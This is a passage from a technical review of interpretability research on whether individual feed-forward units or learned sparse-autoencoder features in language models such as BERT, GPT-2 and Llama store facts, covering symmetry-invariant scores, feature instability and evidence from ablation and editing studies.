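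$$h_i v_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,A_i x, \qquad A_i = v_i u_i^\top.$$

Rescaling the unit changes $A_i$ to $(v_i/c)(c\,u_i)^\top$, which is the same matrix. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, recommend products of this kind for attention heads, such as the product of a head's output and value matrices. Their proposal is mathematical, and they report no experiments. For a gated unit, $g_i$ and $A_i$ together describe the unit completely. But in Llama-7B, $A_i$ would have about 16.8 million entries, while the two vectors that produce it have 8,192 in total, so it is more practical to publish a few of its effects.

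A reader who has found the unit can still edit it if the instructions describe the change in what the unit writes. To add a vector $t$ on a prompt where the activation is $h_i$, we add $t/h_i$ to the value vector. Because the formula divides by each copy's activation, equivalent copies still behave alike after the edit. Reporting the written vector therefore preserves almost everything in the original claim except the unit's number. However, the written vector changes if a unit is split into clones, because each clone writes only part of it.

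### Sets of units and whole layers

Adding up the written vectors of a set of units $S$ solves the problem of clones, as long as the set includes all of them:

$$w_S = \sum_{i \in S} h_i v_i.$$

We lose the ranking within the set, and large contributions can cancel to leave a small total, as in Yu and Ananiadou's scores for capitals. If we report the positive and negative parts separately, the results depend on how finely the layer is divided. For example, splitting unit 2 of the toy layer into clones that contribute 4.5 and −3 raises the positive part of the total from 2.8 to 5.8.

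The sum also doesn't determine which units belong in the set. Researchers still need an invariant score to choose them, or a grouping by function such as the "Texas" group in Llama 3.1 8B. They can then report the effect of zeroing the set, and anyone who can locate the same units can repeat the edit.

If the set contains every unit, the sum is the layer's whole output $y$. Rewriting the layer without changing its function leaves $y$ unchanged, even if the rewriting divides or combines units. Researchers can set $y$ to zero or to its average and report how much the answer's probability falls. This finding applies to layer 9 as a whole, not to any unit in it. Editing also becomes much less precise, because the output matrix of one BERT layer has about 2.4 million weights, while a single value vector has 768.

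### Directions and subspaces of the residual stream

A finding can also describe directions in the residual stream instead of individual feed-forward units. A direction is a vector $d$ of length 1, such as the average difference between the stream on prompts about capitals and on other prompts, scaled to length 1. The dot product $y \cdot d$ measures how far the layer's output $y$ moves the stream in that direction. Several directions together span a subspace. The subspace spanned by the value vectors of a set of units doesn't change when the units are reordered or their value vectors are multiplied by nonzero numbers, because each vector stays on the same line.

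The subspace doesn't depend on how strongly each unit acts, so a unit that contributes almost nothing counts as much as the most important one. Subspaces are also uninformative for large sets of units. In BERT, for example, 768 independent value vectors span the entire stream. Many units can write along the same direction, so a direction doesn't identify which weights to edit.

Sweeney notes that analyses of subspaces and similarity already avoid the problem of coordinate names. This is true within one model, but comparing the directions of two models requires a shared coordinate system for their residual streams. Sweeney tried to build one for Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs. He fitted several kinds of map on 70,656 activation vectors and tested how well each predicted one model's stream from the other's on new text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction,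 and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Map between the two streams | Score on new text |
|---|---|
| Keep every coordinate where it is | −0.971 |
| Reorder the coordinates | −0.742 |
| Rotate | 0.146 |
| Any linear map (ridge regression) | 0.467 |

Even the most flexible map explained less than half of the variation, so a direction found in one of these models has only a rough counterpart in the other.

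Models with a common ancestor share coordinates from the start, and fitting a rotation between them does not reliably improve transfer. Sweeney moved a direction that makes text more positive from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version. It shifted the model's preference by 1.176 in the inherited coordinates and by 1.342 after a fitted rotation. When the transfer went from the mathematics version to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift was 0.938 in the inherited coordinates and 0.794 after a fitted rotation.

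Another approach is to compare only the relations between inputs. If the rows of $X$ are a model's vectors for several tokens, the matrix $XX^\top$ lists the dot product of every pair, and rotating the stream doesn't change it. François and Ravera propose using such matrices in place of the vectors. We can then compare two models without matching their coordinates, by checking whether the same pairs of prompts are similar in both. This comparison describes the models' overall organisation but doesn't show which weights to change for Dublin.

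### When cosine similarity is unreliable

Researchers often measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotations preserve angles, but other changes of coordinates don't. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much this can matter. He took the vector $h$ that a trained network passes to its final linear classifier $W$, and replaced the pair with

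$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}.$$

The classifier's outputs stay the same for any invertible matrix $D$, since $W'h' = Wh$. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, no prediction changed, but the cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.133 on average. In a convolutional network for small photographs, the average change was 0.050.

Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The overlap, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined, was 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap have about 8.4 members in common, so the share of neighbours that changed is closer to 16% than to the roughly 28% Cain infers. A stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, gave 37% of the photographs a different nearest neighbour.

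These were small networks without transformer layers, and Cain can choose $D$ more freely than a language model's weights allow. An arbitrary $D$ amounts to inserting an extra linear layer, while the known symmetries of the residual stream (reorderings, flips and rotations) all preserve cosines.

The hidden activations of a gated layer are less safe, because each unit has its own scale. Suppose the toy layer's activations are $(2, -1.5, 1)$ on one prompt and $(1, 1, 1)$ on another. Their cosine is 0.32. If we scale unit 3 by four, the activations become $(2, -1.5, 4)$ and $(1, 1, 4)$, and the cosine rises to 0.82, although the layer's outputs are the same. More elaborate measures don't necessarily help. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied standard similarity measures to image networks before and after such a rescaling. Eight of them returned a value, and none gave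 the score that identical networks would get.

Cain suggests whitening, which transforms the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Cosines then no longer depend on $D$. But whitening mixes the units together and gives weak directions the same influence as strong ones. In the digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest.

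### Knowledge matrices

Armenta's own proposal is a knowledge matrix, which leaves out the hidden units and records how much each input coordinate contributes to each of a network's outputs. It has a row for every output, a column for every input coordinate, and a last column for the constants. The matrix describes how a network processes one input and, despite its name, has nothing to do with facts. Armenta took the term from earlier work on detecting manipulated images.

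For a ReLU network, the construction relies on the fact that the set of active units usually stays the same when the input changes slightly. Near an input $x$, the network therefore computes a linear function $Jx + c$, and the knowledge matrix is

$$M(x) = [\,J\,\text{diag}(x) \mid c\,].$$

Take a network with inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) = 2, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = 0.$$

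The output, $3h_1 + 5h_2 + 0.5$, equals 6.5 at this input. Only the first unit is active, so near this input the output is $3x_1 - 3x_2 + 3.5$. The matrix has a single row, $(6, -3, 3.5)$, whose entries add up to 6.5. Multiplying $h_1$ by 10 and reducing its output weight from 3 to 0.3 doesn't affect the row, and neither does swapping the two units.

The first columns are gradient times input, calculated separately for each output, and the last column collects the effects of the constants. This applies the idea of gradient times activation to the inputs instead of the hidden units. Armenta acknowledges that the components aren't new and that gradient times input with a column for the constants has the same invariance.

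The invariance goes beyond reordering and rescaling. Armenta proves that two ReLU networks that compute the same function near $x$ have the same matrix, even if their architectures differ, provided that $x$ isn't at a point where a unit switches on or off. Splitting a unit into clones therefore doesn't change the matrix. The theorem requires $\sigma(z)/z$ to be constant around each unit's input, which holds for ReLU but not for GELU or Swish. With a smooth activation function, these ratios still give a matrix whose rows add up to the outputs, but two networks that compute the same function may have different matrices. For Swish, the ratio is $\text{sigmoid}(z)$, the factor that RelP holds constant.

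Armenta defines the matrix for feed-forward and convolutional networks, not for the residual streams of transformers, and tests it only on image classifiers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a full matrix for a ten-token prompt would have about five billion entries, although one row would be enough for a single answer. In the image tests, the matrix allowed direct comparison of three architectures, but ordinary hidden activations were better at detecting manipulated images in five of six tests. The matrix has no entry for any hidden unit, so it can show which parts of an input matter but not which weights to edit.

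### Learned features in place of units

The most popular alternative to single units is a learned dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to reproduce a model's activation vector $h$ from a few active features:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds. There are usually many more features than coordinates in $h$, but training keeps most of them at zero on any given input. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so its features can replace the layer's units.

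A transcoder does not depend on how the hidden units are ordered or scaled, and neither does an autoencoder trained on the residual stream, but an autoencoder trained on the hidden activations of a gated layer depends on their scale. If we multiply unit 3's activations by four, its squared reconstruction errors count 16 times as much, and training may produce different features.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen and colleagues compared features with units on the facts in ParaRel. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. They selected units with AMIG and kept features whose activation was more than 0.3 times the highest. They then removed each selection and measured the relative fall in the correct answer's probability.

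To score interpretability, they showed GPT-4o-mini the three examples that most activated a unit or feature, asked it to predict the activation on six more, and correlated its predictions with the real values. To test erasure, they taught the models 1,500 invented private facts and then tried to remove them. The results below are approximate, and the features come from the residual stream after the feed-forward layer.

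| Measure | Units | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the answer's probability, whole selection removed | 45% | 85% |
| Fall in the answer's probability, one removed | 20% | 60% |
| Interpretability score | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Private facts erased, original wording | 65% | 80% |
| Private facts erased, other wordings | 25% | 70% |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 20% | 70% |

The gaps are large, but the first two rows don't compare like with like. To remove a unit, the team set its activation to zero. To remove a feature, they replaced the model's activation with a reconstruction from the remaining features. A reconstruction is never perfect, so this changes the activation even if no feature is removed. If the full reconstruction alone halved the answer's probability, a feature with no effect would appear to lower it by 50%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids the problem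 by adding the reconstruction error back:

$$h = \hat h + e.$$

With $e$ held constant, only removing a feature changes the model's outputs. Without this correction, we can't tell how much of the advantage in *The Knowledge Microscope* comes from the features themselves.

Chen and colleagues also argue that features respond more specifically to their facts than units do. They varied the share of facts from five chosen relations between 0% and 100% of the input. The average activation of the matching features rose with the share, while the units' average started well above zero and changed little. But Gemma's layers are gated, so an average of raw unit activations depends on arbitrary signs and scales. Sparse training, by contrast, pushes features towards zero on unrelated text. Arora and colleagues are more favourable to units, having found that they could describe a model's behaviour about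 as sparsely with feed-forward units as with autoencoder features.

Features are at their greatest disadvantage in editing because they aren't part of the model. Zeroing a feature changes an activation while the model runs but leaves the weights alone. For the erasure test, Chen and colleagues therefore had to translate features back into weights. Their method, FeatureEdit, finds the large entries of a feature's decoded vector and zeroes individual weights in the feed-forward output matrix. They call this translation "suboptimal". As printed, the rule also uses the feature's number as the row number in the weight matrix, so renumbering the features would change which weights it zeroes.

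### Features have arbitrary numbers too

Like BERT's hidden units, the features in a dictionary can be reordered without changing what the dictionary computes. Standard training fixes their scale by giving every decoder vector a length of 1, but nothing fixes their order. A label such as "feature 12,314" therefore identifies a feature only within a particular dictionary.

Another result in *The Knowledge Microscope* depends on how features are numbered. Chen and colleagues compared dictionaries with one, two, four and eight times 9,216 features. They expected a feature at position $p$ in the smallest dictionary to correspond to positions $np$ to $np + n - 1$ in one $n$ times larger. They reported overlaps of 88% to 94% and concluded that features for facts stay in similar regions. But renumbering one dictionary would destroy the overlap without changing any of its features, so the result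 can't show that facts belong in particular regions.

Features also depend on the dictionary's training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors and the two decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

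Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest match in the other dictionary had an unrelated meaning. A researcher looking for a "capital of Ireland" feature might therefore find it in one dictionary and miss it in another, even though the language model is the same. Units don't have this problem, because they are already in the model's file. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's makers that all its autoencoders started from the same random seed, so they can't be used to test whether features change with the seed.

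Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features did much less damage than removing the stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. More training didn't eliminate the unstable features, which still made up about 8% of the total after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that dictionaries can function alike without having the same features.

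Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. An autoencoder with an ordinary ReLU and a penalty on activity had only 0.3% unstable features, but it reproduced 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the main version. Good interpretability scores don't show that features are stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

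Unstable features from different dictionaries tended to span the same subspace. The team reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The plane was much more reproducible than the individual directions found within it. Reporting the subspace is therefore safer for an unstable feature, although it gives up the single named feature that made the dictionary attractive.

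## Do the top-ranked units really store the fact?

Even if a published unit number is correct and the score behind it is unchanged by every symmetry of the layer, a high rank is evidence that the unit influences the answer, not that it stores the fact. Removing a fuse silences a radio in the same way, although the music doesn't come from the fuse. A good case for storage also needs evidence that the units' influence is specific to the fact, that it doesn't depend on the wording of the question, and that changing the units changes the fact wherever it comes up.

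### The evidence for storage

The main evidence comes from interventions. When Dai and colleagues zeroed their chosen units, the correct answer's probability fell far more than when they zeroed units chosen by activation. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared the units chosen for a prompt with an equal number of random units. Suppressing or amplifying the chosen units changed the answer's probability much more in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

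*Cracking Factual Knowledge*, by the same group, selected units for a set of facts, then fine-tuned the models on altered versions of those facts. The units whose weights changed most overlapped with the selected ones by 80% in GPT-2 and 82% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 3% and 0.6% for random units. But this may only be another sign of influence. In plain gradient descent, the change to a unit's value vector is proportional to its activation, and the change to its input weights is proportional to the gradient that reaches it. The attribution score is also computed from activation and gradient, so high-scoring units should change a lot regardless of where the fact is stored.

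Some of the strongest causal evidence comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, which describes "entity cells" in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one person or thing. Suppressing an entity's cells makes the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating a single cell is often enough to make it recall facts that fit the entity. The paper claims this only for a substantial subset of entities. It also describes the cells as access points, so a cell for Ireland would help the model look up Dublin but needn't contain the link between the two.

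### Is the effect specific to the fact?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar. For example, the plural noun in "Carl cures those horses" requires "those" instead of "that". The researchers took 283 such determiner-noun pairs, put each into 1,000 sentences, and searched BERT for the determiner's "knowledge neurons".

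Niu and colleagues found two units that track grammatical number. The procedure selected unit 2096 in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", but never for plurals. It selected unit 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those". (Layers and units are counted from zero.) The grammar units were in the same top layers as the units for facts. The attribution patterns for different prompts also agreed to a similar degree for grammar and facts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.55 to 0.67 for six grammar tasks and 0.26 to 0.68 for six factual relations.

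Zeroing the plural unit made BERT less likely to choose plural words such as "several" and more likely to choose most singular ones. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which more often goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that these units respond to which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

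The method also finds a few high-scoring units for other regularities, so finding them for a fact isn't a special sign of factual memory. This doesn't refute Dai and colleagues, because a layer could contain both units for grammar and units for facts. Whether a reliable pattern that produces "Dublin" counts as knowledge depends partly on how we define knowledge.

The grammar edits also rarely changed BERT's final choice. On average, they made "this" about four times as probable and cut the probability of "these" to about 45% of what it had been. Together, these changes shift the odds toward "this" by a factor of about nine, so if "these" was 100 times as probable as "this" before the edit, BERT would still choose "these". In the four tests, accuracy fell by between 2.0 and 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced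 the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

*Darkness Visible* raises a different problem with specificity. It scored the units in GPT-2 Small's last layer on 20 factual prompts, and eight units each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 units belonged to a group of 27 that the paper identifies with routing, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. If the top-ranked units stored facts about Paris, Jupiter and gold, they should differ from prompt to prompt.

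Comparing paraphrases of one fact can't remove units like these, because they score highly on every paraphrase. But the experiment covers only one layer of a small model, and the paper leaves open whether the units in BERT are also routing units. In BERT, facts from different relations shared almost no units.

### Does the wording decide which units rank highest?

If a few units store a fact, they should rank highly however someone asks for it. Chen and colleagues selected units separately for each paraphrase in ParaRel and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

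$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of units selected for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of units selected for any wording}}.$$

For example, if three wordings select units {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}, only unit 3 of the seven recurs, so the consistency is 1/7.

With a fixed cutoff and Dai and colleagues' score, they classified 44% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in Llama 2 7B and 84% in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3, two other attribution methods gave almost the same share. These percentages depend on the cutoff, and a second cutoff gave 59%, 79% and 77%. The scores themselves are more informative. Inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 or 0.04, and even the "consistent" facts averaged only 0.16 to 0.21, so about four-fifths of their units appeared for just one wording. (The paper also reports a highly significant difference between the two groups, but it formed the groups using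 the same score, so a difference was certain.)

They then erased facts by setting the selected units' weights to zero. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The best possible score in each of the three middle columns is 1.

| Facts | Units erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | selected for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
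| Inconsistent | selected for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | selected for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | high average, low variation across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the units for one wording had almost no effect on other wordings. Erasing the units for all wordings removed more of the fact but badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that these units are specific to the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them. When they suppressed a prompt's strongest attention scores, the units for that prompt became less active, while the units for other wordings hardly changed.

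The last row gives some support to the idea of knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues' procedure keeps only units that recur across wordings. When Chen and colleagues favoured units that score steadily across wordings, erasure worked nearly as well for other wordings as for the original, with little damage. However, the wordings used in the test had also helped to choose the units, so the result might be worse for new wordings.

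For some relations, very few units recur. When Niu and colleagues initially required a unit to pass on 70% of prompts, they found an average of only 0.17 units per fact about people's fields of work, so at least five facts in six had none. To reach the target of two to five units, they had to lower the requirement to about 52% on average.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, made a similar comparison in GPT-J, an older model with plain feed-forward layers. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o write four more versions of each prompt, and selected an average of 15.3 units per prompt. They report an overlap between versions of 37.3% in their detailed results, but 27.5% in their introduction. They consider either figure too low for units that store a fact. Both are still far higher than chance, since two random lists of 15 from GPT-J's 458,752 units would almost never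 share even one. The selection therefore depends on something the versions have in common as well as on their wording.

### A test against random units

Huang and colleagues also repeated Dai and colleagues' interventions with random units as a control. They counted how often the correct answer's probability moved in the expected direction.

| Intervention in GPT-J | Selected units | Random units |
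|---|---|---|
| Doubling activations raised the probability | 85.1% | 72.3% |
| Zeroing activations lowered the probability | 72.4% | 82.6% |

Zeroing random units lowered the probability more often than zeroing the selected ones. This doesn't rule out storage, because the table shows only whether the probability fell, not by how much. A fall from 0.6000 to 0.5999 counts as much as a fall from 0.6 to 0.1, so the selected units could have far larger effects than the random ones and still lower the probability less often. But zeroing the selected units failed to lower the probability for more than a quarter of the prompts, which is more damaging to the storage claim because the method had selected those units for supporting the answer.

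The team also tested larger components. One method assigns a fact to a chain of connected components, but the chains for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 7.2%. Running a chain alone put the right answer first in 12.3% of cases.

Huang and colleagues propose that models localise capabilities such as arithmetic instead of individual facts. They averaged attribution scores over a whole dataset, kept the units with extreme averages, and reported an overlap of 96.42% on school mathematics problems. Averaging over many problems makes almost any score more stable, so the high overlap doesn't show that capabilities are more localised than facts. For a fair comparison, they would need to average over as many prompts for each fact.

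### Several sets of units for one fact

A ranking can also find units that really do carry a fact and still give a misleading picture, because other units carry it too. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* calls such units degenerate knowledge neurons. In its definition, a fact has several sets of units, any one of which is enough for the model to express it. If $B_1, \ldots, B_n$ are the sets and $P(S)$ is the answer's probability when only the sets in $S$ are active, then

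$$P(\text{all sets}) \approx P(B_i) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{no sets}) \ll P(B_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

To find the sets, the team first selects knowledge neurons with AMIG, its version of integrated gradients. The team then defines the distance between two units in neighbouring layers as one divided by the size of the weight that connects them, so strongly connected units are close together. As the allowed distance grows, units join into clusters. The method keeps clusters that persist over a wide range of distances and can express the fact by themselves.

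By this definition, the answer's probability should fall suddenly when the last set is suppressed, and in the experiments it did. Suppressing some of the sets generally lowered the probability by less than 20%, while suppressing all of them lowered it by about 40% to 60%. In an earlier version of the paper, the average drops for GPT-2 were 9.3% with some sets suppressed and 55.6% with all of them suppressed.

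Each set also helps to express other facts, so the sets are not just backups. In the paper's illustration, one set also helps to express the capital of China, and another the capital of the United States. "The units that store the fact" is therefore a poor description, because the model can express the fact without any one of the sets, and each set is also used for other facts. However, the method kept only clusters that could express the fact, so the experiments don't show how common this arrangement is. Even with all the sets suppressed, the answer often kept about half its probability, which suggests that units outside the list also contribute.

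### When the effects of units don't add up

Scores for single units are easiest to interpret if their effects add up. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested this for units that affect behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Let $\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta F_j$ be the changes in the output when they remove each unit alone, and $\Delta F_{ij}$ the change when they remove both. The error from adding the separate effects is

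$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{\lvert \Delta F_{ij} - \Delta F_i - \Delta F_j \rvert}{\lvert \Delta F_{ij} \rvert}.$$

If removing one unit lowers the output by 2, removing the other lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6, the error is 1/6. The team tested all 105 pairs of the top 15 units in each of four models.

| Model | Average error, same layer | Average error, different layers |
|---|---|---|
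| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In the last two models, the effects of single units were too small to distinguish from noise, so those rows can't be used to test additivity. In Llama, adding up the separate effects predicted the combined effect well within a layer but was off by about a quarter across layers. This fits the architecture, because removing a unit can't change the activations of others in its own layer, which all read the same input, but it does change the input to every later layer.

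Liu and colleagues go further and state that effects within a layer add up exactly. That doesn't follow, because later layers and the final conversion to probabilities can respond nonlinearly to the combined change. In the earlier example, units A and B could each produce most of the answer, so removing either one had no effect, but removing both lowered the probability by 0.6. Adding the two separate effects predicts no change, which gives an error of 1, even if A and B are in the same layer.

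Their test could easily miss such pairs. For Qwen3-4B, they counted a pair only if at least one unit had a large effect by itself, which neither A nor B would. The test also provides little evidence about facts, because they didn't test any. Interactions may explain why zeroing 20 high-scoring units at once raised the correct answer's probability in *Darkness Visible*. Even if each unit's score equals the effect of removing it alone, the scores don't guarantee the direction of the effect of removing all 20 together.

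### Disagreement between rankings

Different methods can also rank the same units differently. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three rankings of the 768 coordinates in multilingual BERT's word vectors for grammatical properties such as tense and gender. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units. Two rankings came from probes, small classifiers that learn to read a property from the vectors. The third compared each coordinate's average value for words with different values of the property.

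In all 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the three top-100 lists had more coordinates in common than the 1.7 expected by chance, but they still differed enough to change the conclusions. One probe's ranking was the best for predicting a property from a few coordinates, but ranking by simple averages was usually better at finding coordinates that the model used. In some cases, a good classifier with a deliberately reversed ranking predicted better than another classifier with its own best ranking. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which coordinates the model uses.

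The choice of intervention mattered just as much. For gender in layer 2 of the Spanish data, zeroing the top 50 coordinates caused errors in 1% of predictions. Moving the same coordinates towards their typical values for the other gender caused errors in 49%, and in 37% of predictions the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. Anyone who tried only zeroing would have concluded that these coordinates hardly matter.

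### Does a successful edit show where a fact is?

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which replaces a fact by changing the output matrix of one feed-forward layer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name the subject so that the model answers wrongly, then restores the model's internal states one at a time to see which bring back the right answer. The traces pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, and successful edits there seemed to confirm that these layers held the facts.

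Hase and colleagues (2023) challenged this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They compared the tracing results with the success of edits in different layers and found that tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. Huang and colleagues later edited each layer of GPT-J in turn and found that other layers worked about as well as the one ROME uses. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can write "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh "Ottawa" from another. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override the fact, but the original may still be stored in a different layer.

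Niu and colleagues tested whether the editing method ROME changes a fact or only how the model completes a particular sentence. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked on their own prompts at least 96% of the time, but only 52% carried over to synonyms and about 24% to the reversed statement. The figures for Llama 2 7B were 100%, 58% and about 34%.

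The synonym test is a more serious problem for ROME than the reversed prompt, because a model may well store "Canada's capital" and "the country whose capital is Ottawa" separately, and a perfect edit to one would then leave the other unchanged. The reversed prompt also competes with a true fact about Italy. These tests used ROME, not edits to single knowledge neurons, so they bear on the wider idea that feed-forward weights store facts. Niu and colleagues suggest studying the whole circuit, including attention. They disagree with Hase's team, who think a better understanding of the mechanism may not help with editing.

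### Which failures could symmetry explain?

A difference in numbering can't explain why two wordings of a fact select different units, because both lists refer to the same file. Arbitrary signs and scales can't explain it either. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J have none, and in Llama they don't affect integrated gradients from zero. The disagreements Antverg and Belinkov found between rankings also arose within a single file.

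Edits may be an exception. Chen and colleagues replaced facts in Llama by adding and subtracting word embeddings. The effect of such an edit depends on each unit's sign and scale, so some edits may have failed because the activation happened to be negative. But erasure, which doesn't depend on sign or scale, failed in the same way. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the units found with one wording scored 0.04 on other wordings, and replacement scored 0.08.

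Scale could also affect which degenerate sets *Cracking Factual Knowledge* finds in Llama 2. A gated unit's connections to later units depend on its value vector. Scaling the unit by four makes those connections four times weaker and the distances four times longer, so the clusters can change. Once the sets are fixed, the effect of suppressing them does not depend on scale.

Splitting a unit into clones would reproduce part of the redundancy. But clones are always active together, so they can't explain sets that respond to different facts, such as one set that is active for China's capital and another for the United States' capital.
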